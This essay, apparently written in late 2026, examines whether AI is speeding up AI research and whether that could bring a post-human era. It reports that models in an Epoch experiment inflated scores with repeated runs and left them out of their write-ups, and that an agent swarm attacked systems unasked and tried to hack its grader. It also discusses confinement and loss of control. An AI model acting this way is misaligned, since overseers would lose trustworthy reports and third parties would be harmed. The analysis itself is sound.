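AI looks much less capable in tests where it works alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a new training method. Epoch compared the results with a method humans had recently developed, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method, and neither had internet access.

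On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15 per cent after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains that came from breaking the task's rules. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs so that chance would produce some higher scores. Fable 5 described these runs in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left them out. A person would have to check everything such an agent reported, which could use up a lot of the time it saved.

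Knowing the human method was not enough for AI models to match the original result. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had apparently memorised the paper, and Epoch gave Fable 5 the full text in a separate test, but none of the three matched it. AI therefore still has difficulty carrying out a known idea well, at least on this problem.

The comparison is harsh in that Epoch chose a human method that had worked well enough to publish, and most human ideas fail. A typical researcher with one attempt and the same chips might not have matched it either. The experiment is also a poor measure of how useful the models are to someone who can spot their mistakes. It is good evidence against full automation but only weak evidence against a speed-up.

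Two other tests support the same conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions with unpublished answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye tested six models on eleven tasks from Epoch's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The best two met 65 per cent of the standards Epoch would apply to a person's work.

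AI's remaining weakness may be judging which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in *TASTE* (August 2026) by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models. Two scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

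With only 92 pairs, guessing would score 60 per cent or more about one time in thirty, so we can't be sure that even the best model had any skill. The lack of improvement is more informative, because the newer models are much better at almost everything else. It conflicts with Anthropic's finding that Claude is getting better at choosing the next step in a research session, but Anthropic tested short-term decisions, while *TASTE* used experts' opinions of whole proposals. Claude could be improving at practical decisions during an experiment without getting better at choosing a research programme.

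### Whether the estimates fit together

Cotra uses the doubling at Anthropic to work out how much faster its researchers must have become. If training compute and better algorithms used to contribute equally to progress, and only algorithms have sped up, then algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If researchers and chips for experiments are equally important for finding better algorithms, the pace of improvement on the same chips rises with the square root of research labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour.

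Cotra gets a range of four to nine times when she varies these assumptions. She raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a roughly twelvefold gain from the newest internal models, which she finds surprisingly close to her estimate.

Running the same calculation in reverse gives the overall pace that each estimate of researchers' productivity implies. The last column assumes that algorithms used to supply four-fifths of progress, which is closer to Kaplan's statement that they have dominated it.

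| Researchers' speed-up | Source | Overall pace if algorithms supplied half of progress | If they supplied four-fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Highest value figure in METR's May survey | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | Anthropic's poll in March | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 times | Later informal reports at Anthropic | 2.2 times | 3.0 times |

A twofold gain would explain most of the 1.4-fold acceleration that METR found across all developers, but not the near-doubling at Anthropic. A fourfold gain would explain the part of that near-doubling due to AI, a speedup of roughly 1.7 times, if algorithms accounted for four-fifths of earlier progress. The survey and the assessment are therefore more consistent than they seem, especially since people at Anthropic may benefit from AI more than most.

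The twelvefold figure is harder to accept because it implies a pace up to three times the old one, faster than METR's central estimate. Staff may be exaggerating, as they have before. But models take months to train, so a very recent productivity gain would not yet fully show up in test scores. If the twelvefold gain is real, Anthropic's models should improve noticeably faster in 2027 than they did in 2026, unless its planned pause in training hides the difference.

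### How the forecasts have fared

In a 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting events) about the possibility that AI would compress years of progress into months. The experts gave a 20 per cent chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8 per cent.

A threefold acceleration has not clearly happened yet. METR's best estimates are 1.4 times across developers and 1.9 times at Anthropic, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were already close to 3. More than two years remain before the end of January 2029, and the pace has risen substantially in the past year. The superforecasters' 8 per cent forecast now looks too low. The experts' 20 per cent probably does too, unless the acceleration proves to be a one-time jump.

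Much more recent forecasts were also low. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. They all follow AI research closely, so their surprise is some evidence that the change was real and not just what they had set out to find.

### Which data would decide

The evidence consistently indicates that AI now does a large share of the coding, while people still choose the direction and catch many of the mistakes. The main conflict is that METR attributes most of a near-doubling at Anthropic to AI, whereas Google DeepMind had similar tools and reported no speed-up in October. The two companies could resolve much of this conflict by publishing the same three monthly series: how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how many chips their researchers have for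 experiments, and how much work their agents do. If AI is the cause, efficiency should grow faster after agents start doing more work, even in months when the supply of chips hardly changes.

OpenAI has come closest to publishing the information needed to tell whether AI is already speeding up AI research. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers agent use, how researchers spend their time, the number of experiments and the company's own version of the Epoch index. Much of the necessary information about Anthropic already exists in the parts of METR's assessment that Anthropic redacted.

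Interruptions could be even more informative. In July and August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons and tracked how its use of compute changed. In one week, researchers used 59 per cent fewer chips for Astra, but offset about 85 per cent of that reduction by using more chips for other models. A company could similarly test the effect of its agents by withdrawing them from randomly chosen teams for a few weeks. If those teams found half as many useful improvements with the same chips, the speed-up would be real, and the company wouldn't have to rely on researchers' impressions of their own productivity.

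## Would faster AI research bring a post-human era quickly?

If AI research sped up tenfold, the only immediate result would be that a few companies had better models sooner. For Vinge's post-human era to begin, those models would have to surpass people at much more than AI research and have large effects outside the companies' computers. People would also have to fail to slow them down, and then lose or give up control of the important decisions. Any of these steps could take much longer than the research breakthrough.

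### Work that is easy to check

The feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion requires only AI that is good at AI research. In one version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into research, so AI could improve algorithms faster and faster while becoming only slowly more useful in the rest of the economy.

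The outcome depends on how much broad capability each improvement in algorithms adds, and whether that amount shrinks. Suppose one doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds four points of broad capability, the next adds two, the next adds one, and so on. The total gain never exceeds eight points, even if efficiency doubles every day. Cunningham and colleagues think something like this could happen if present methods are enough for AI to beat people at optimising algorithms but there is too little data to teach it other practical skills.

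They admit the division is too sharp. A narrow acceleration would probably also speed up other work that a computer can easily check, including much of mathematics and programming.

Mathematics is the best test case, because AI went from almost no discoveries to famous ones in little more than a year. In April 2025 Patel remarked that, as far as he knew, models that had memorized nearly every known fact had not discovered anything. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), published in August, counted three problems from well-known lists that people had solved with AI that year. One was the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial equations can be reversed, which Alpöge and Claude Fable disproved in three or more dimensions. At the time, six of the seven Millennium Prize problems were still open. By 22 November the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid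 flow, and the Riemann hypothesis had been settled, leaving four open.

The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, but checking the proof took about a day. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, describes how it was done. Eight days before Alpöge announced the proof, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four things to check before trusting a Lean proof written by AI:

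1. The statement is the one people wanted proved.
2. The whole of the code compiles.
3. Nobody has slipped in a changed definition or an extra assumption.
4. A fault in Lean itself has not let a false step through.

Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released the proof only as code, with no paper. He could do that because nobody has to follow the argument to confirm it is valid. Alpöge had used a statement of the hypothesis that specialists had already examined many times. Dozens of people compiled the code and got identical files. Several independently written programs then checked every step, the fastest in three minutes and fifteen seconds.

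Few other fields have anything like this. METR looked for changes of pace in many fields and found the sharpest in the discovery of software security flaws.

| What METR counted | 2025 | 2026 | Change in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 6 | 39 by 5 August | About 11 times |
| Flaws in curl, which transfers files | 9 | 36 by 24 June | About 8 times |
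| Flaws in the browser Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | About 2.8 times |
| New papers a month in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics | 368 on average | 743 in July | About 2 times |

These counts don't measure the consequences of the discoveries. The security firm VulnCheck found that the number of known flaws grew by 45 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers had exploited grew by only 10 per cent. Attackers may still catch up, since they often exploit a flaw long after someone discloses it.

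Easy checking doesn't seem to be enough by itself to speed up progress, however. METR also followed seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, including Stockfish, and found no clear acceleration in any of them, although a computer can score almost all of them automatically. This puzzled METR. People may have spent more on using AI to find security flaws, the remaining improvements may be unusually hard for AI, or companies may be keeping their best discoveries secret. The finding matters because these problems are closer to AI research than number theory is.

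It may already be partly out of date. In November, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), calls the two big open problems in optimization. One is a new method for linear programming, the mathematics behind much industrial planning, with a guarantee on its number of steps that nobody had proved for any earlier method. But a better guarantee doesn't necessarily make companies' software faster.

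Science as a whole showed less sign of accelerating, at least by June. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, examined papers and abstracts on a public archive and found that the number of papers had grown fastest in AI. Individual papers did not seem to contain more results, and published theorems had no fewer errors than in 2022. Counting figures, tables and theorems is a crude way to measure science, and the archive leaves out most of biology and medicine. Still, if AI had already made scientists several times as productive, the data should probably show some sign of it.

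A narrow acceleration could become a broad one. While trying to raise its score on a benchmark, an AI might find a method that lets models learn a new job from a few examples, as people do. Such a method would remove the shortage of data that separates the two kinds of capability. Cunningham and colleagues mention this possibility, and Patel expects the same kind of spillover. Nobody knows whether such a method is easy to find, and a company could spend years improving everything it can measure without finding it.

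### Trials, robots and firms

Even broadly capable AI would take time to change society. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, treats capability, deployment and the transformation of society as three separate stages. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

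The 69-year gap is hard to take literally. The 2116 date had been 2164 in a survey only a year earlier, so the researchers can't have had very firm views about it. Most forecasters have also moved their dates for capable AI much closer since then. But the answers suggest that many experts think machines could be able to do a job long before they actually do it.

Drug development involves delays that intelligence alone doesn't remove. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a Phase 3 trial a dose of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. The trial's lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if all goes well, according to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026).

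A superhuman AI could shorten parts of drug development. It might choose better candidates, so that fewer trials fail, and it might find an early sign in the blood that predicts how a patient will fare. It could also plan many trials at once. Suppose that discovering a drug takes four years and testing it takes six. Instant discovery would only cut the total from ten years to six, but companies might by then have hundreds of good drugs instead of one. Testing time would delay the first results, but it would do much less to limit how many arrive together.

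Some medical research would still take years, however capable the AI was. Scarring of the lungs gets worse over months and years, so doctors have to wait to see whether a drug slows it. Side effects can also take years to appear. An AI might one day predict these outcomes by simulating the body, but it would first need data from real people to check the simulation, and regulators would have to agree to trust it. Amdahl's law applies here as it does to AI research, because the time spent observing patients limits how much AI can speed up the whole process.

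Optimists about AI also tend to expect medical advances to take years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). That would be extremely fast for medicine, but much slower than Vinge's month or two.

Robots would let AI act on the physical world without waiting for people. They have improved a lot but still make too many mistakes for most unsupervised work. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid robot running its models packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. If each step of a twenty-step job had a 96 per cent chance of success, the robot would finish without a mistake only 44 per cent of the time. Artificial Analysis reported in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) that the best general-purpose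 language model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts in a test with a simulated humanoid.

Better software could correct these mistakes quickly, and every robot could receive it on the same day. But manufacturers would still have to build the robots, which need motors, batteries and metal, and a factory's machines limit its output until somebody builds more. A superhuman AI could design better factories and keep them running day and night, but today's factories would have to make the equipment for the first ones, at something like today's speed.

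So far, only about a quarter of American firms use existing AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), though more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms do. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three.

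The national figures don't show a takeoff either. American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), but part of that growth came from businesses investing in building AI rather than from using it. Output per hour, which would rise if AI were making workers much more productive, was 2.1 per cent higher than a year before. That is at the low end of the range for the past two years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026).

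Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption fits all this well. The usual reply is that firms adopt present AI slowly because it is hard to use, and that a superhuman AI would be much easier to use because it could learn a firm's methods and handle the reorganisation itself. This reply is probably right about a lot of office work, where a company could add a thousand AI employees in an afternoon. It is less convincing where the delay comes from laws or from people who have a right to refuse.

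The post-human era Vinge predicts depends on who drives events, so it could begin long before AI brought cheap medicine or automatic factories. A superhuman AI could influence a great deal through computers, money and people willing to follow its advice.

### Whether competition makes it unstoppable

People might also decide to slow AI down. Vinge thought they would fail because he expected the competitive advantage of automation to outweigh even deadly fear. He wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will".

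This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each competitor might prefer that everyone slow down rather than race, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies described much the same problem in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Unlike Vinge, they thought it could be solved, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone at once.

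Amodei called for a slowdown in September, mainly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already opposed the idea. Agreeing required no sacrifice, so a better test of willingness to slow down came in November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend).

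Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right, a leading company has given up a real part of its lead, which Vinge's argument suggests it should not do. One reader of StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway, but outsiders can't easily tell whether that is true.

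Anthropic's six-week training delay probably has little effect on how soon dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project's model estimates a median effect of two to three days, which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so its researchers can keep finding better algorithms and use them when training resumes.

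Waiting periods would do more. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training it. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives these median estimates:

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
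|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period sets a minimum generation time, which prevents runaway growth in Ord's model. A 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations of models a year, each helping to build the next. But the estimates for the longer wait assume that the rule covers every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

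Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short. He supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of the runaway and a critical level of capability. Fourteen days for each generation would total twelve weeks.

Anthropic gives the same reason as Vinge for not going further. Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He hopes that a company near the front can lead its rivals to adopt safer practices. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing to stay in front also drives its rivals to race to superintelligence.

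Laws could change this, because a company loses much less by slowing down if its competitors have to slow down too. Karpf (2026) makes this point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* and argues that the companies should not set the pace. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals that members of the US Congress had put forward by early December. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

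None of these proposals is law, and they might come too late. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would not start until 18 months later, in mid-2028. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A rule about releases would also have limited effect on an intelligence explosion, because a company can use a model for its own research without releasing it.

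Governments can act quickly when they want to. Parekh reports that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. Local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of that year, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

Vinge's argument is strongest when many people could secretly do what a ban forbids. At present only a few companies can train a frontier model, and they depend on enormous data centres and a few chip makers, which a government can find. Enforcement will get harder as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, a training run that costs a billion dollars today will cost about 37 million in three years and about 4 million in five. A ban that governments can enforce now could become very hard to enforce within a decade, unless they also limited research on algorithms.

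A national law would also leave other countries free to continue. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, so he wants the US to seek an international agreement. Nobody has tested whether such an agreement would hold. Vinge assumed it would not, although governments have kept some agreements limiting weapons they wanted.

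Even if Vinge was right that the singularity can't be prevented, delaying it may be worthwhile. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. Vinge himself compared the singularity to an avalanche, which nobody can stop but which small things set off. He wrote that "we are the initiators" and have some freedom to choose how it starts.

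### Whether a superhuman machine would be anyone's tool

Vinge argued that superhuman machines would no more be our tools than humans are the tools of rabbits. AI developers design their models, choose what the models learn and test them before release, though not very reliably. Rabbits had no such influence over humans, so the comparison doesn't show that humans would automatically lose control.

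Vinge considered two ways of keeping control of superhuman machines, one of which was confinement. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine the machines, examine what they produced and use it safely. Vinge answered with his story of the prisoner who outwits slow-thinking masters. The story assumes that the machine is confined and wants to escape. But companies now sell agents that browse the web and run their own code, because an agent that can act is more useful than one that can only answer.

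The other way to control the machine is to build rules into it. Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to work would make it clearly less able, so competition would favour the more dangerous versions. This is only partly true, since customers also want an agent that does what they ask. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to build in some kinds of control, though a weaker one when a failure harms someone other than the customer.

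A recent incident shows how incomplete that control is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked computer systems without being asked to, sacrificed individual agents for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. The agents were somewhere between ordinary tools and rulers, and they seem to have pursued success at a task far too single-mindedly.

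An AI can be better than people at something without ruling them. Stockfish has been better at chess than any human for years, but it has no power over people. The cleverest people in a country seldom run it, because power also depends on money, weapons, political office and the loyalty of others. A superhuman AI would have to get these by force or deception, or people would have to hand them over.

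People may be more likely to lose authority over decisions by handing it to AI, because each step could look sensible. In the experiments on mixed human-AI teams, people often made a stronger AI's answers worse. A firm or an army that noticed this would have a reason to stop letting people overrule the AI, and its competitors would have a reason to follow. This applies Vinge's argument about competition to authority instead of technology.

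AI leaders argued about this publicly in November 2026. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

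Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car, and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

His distinction is clear for a single car, but less clear for a system that runs a city's traffic, sets hospital priorities or plans a national budget. A useful test is whether people still choose the aim and can take the task back. Passengers can replace a driverless taxi with a human driver. If an AI had run a power grid for twenty years and no engineer still understood the grid, the legal right to switch the AI off might be of little use because nobody would be ready to take over.

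How easily people can check the work matters here too. Mathematicians can accept a proof they can't read without giving Claude any authority, because they trust a small program that checks each step. There is no such program for a budget or a peace treaty. People who wanted to use superhuman judgement on these questions would have to take much of it on trust, or limit themselves to advice they could understand.

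Vinge imagined a benign version of the post-human era in which unaltered people might keep "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". A society could drift into that without any takeover if officials kept every legal power but almost always followed the AI's recommendations. This shift could happen within a few years of superhuman AI, since following advice requires no new factories or clinical trials. It could also take generations, or stop partway, if voters insisted on making some decisions themselves and accepted that they would sometimes choose worse than the AI.
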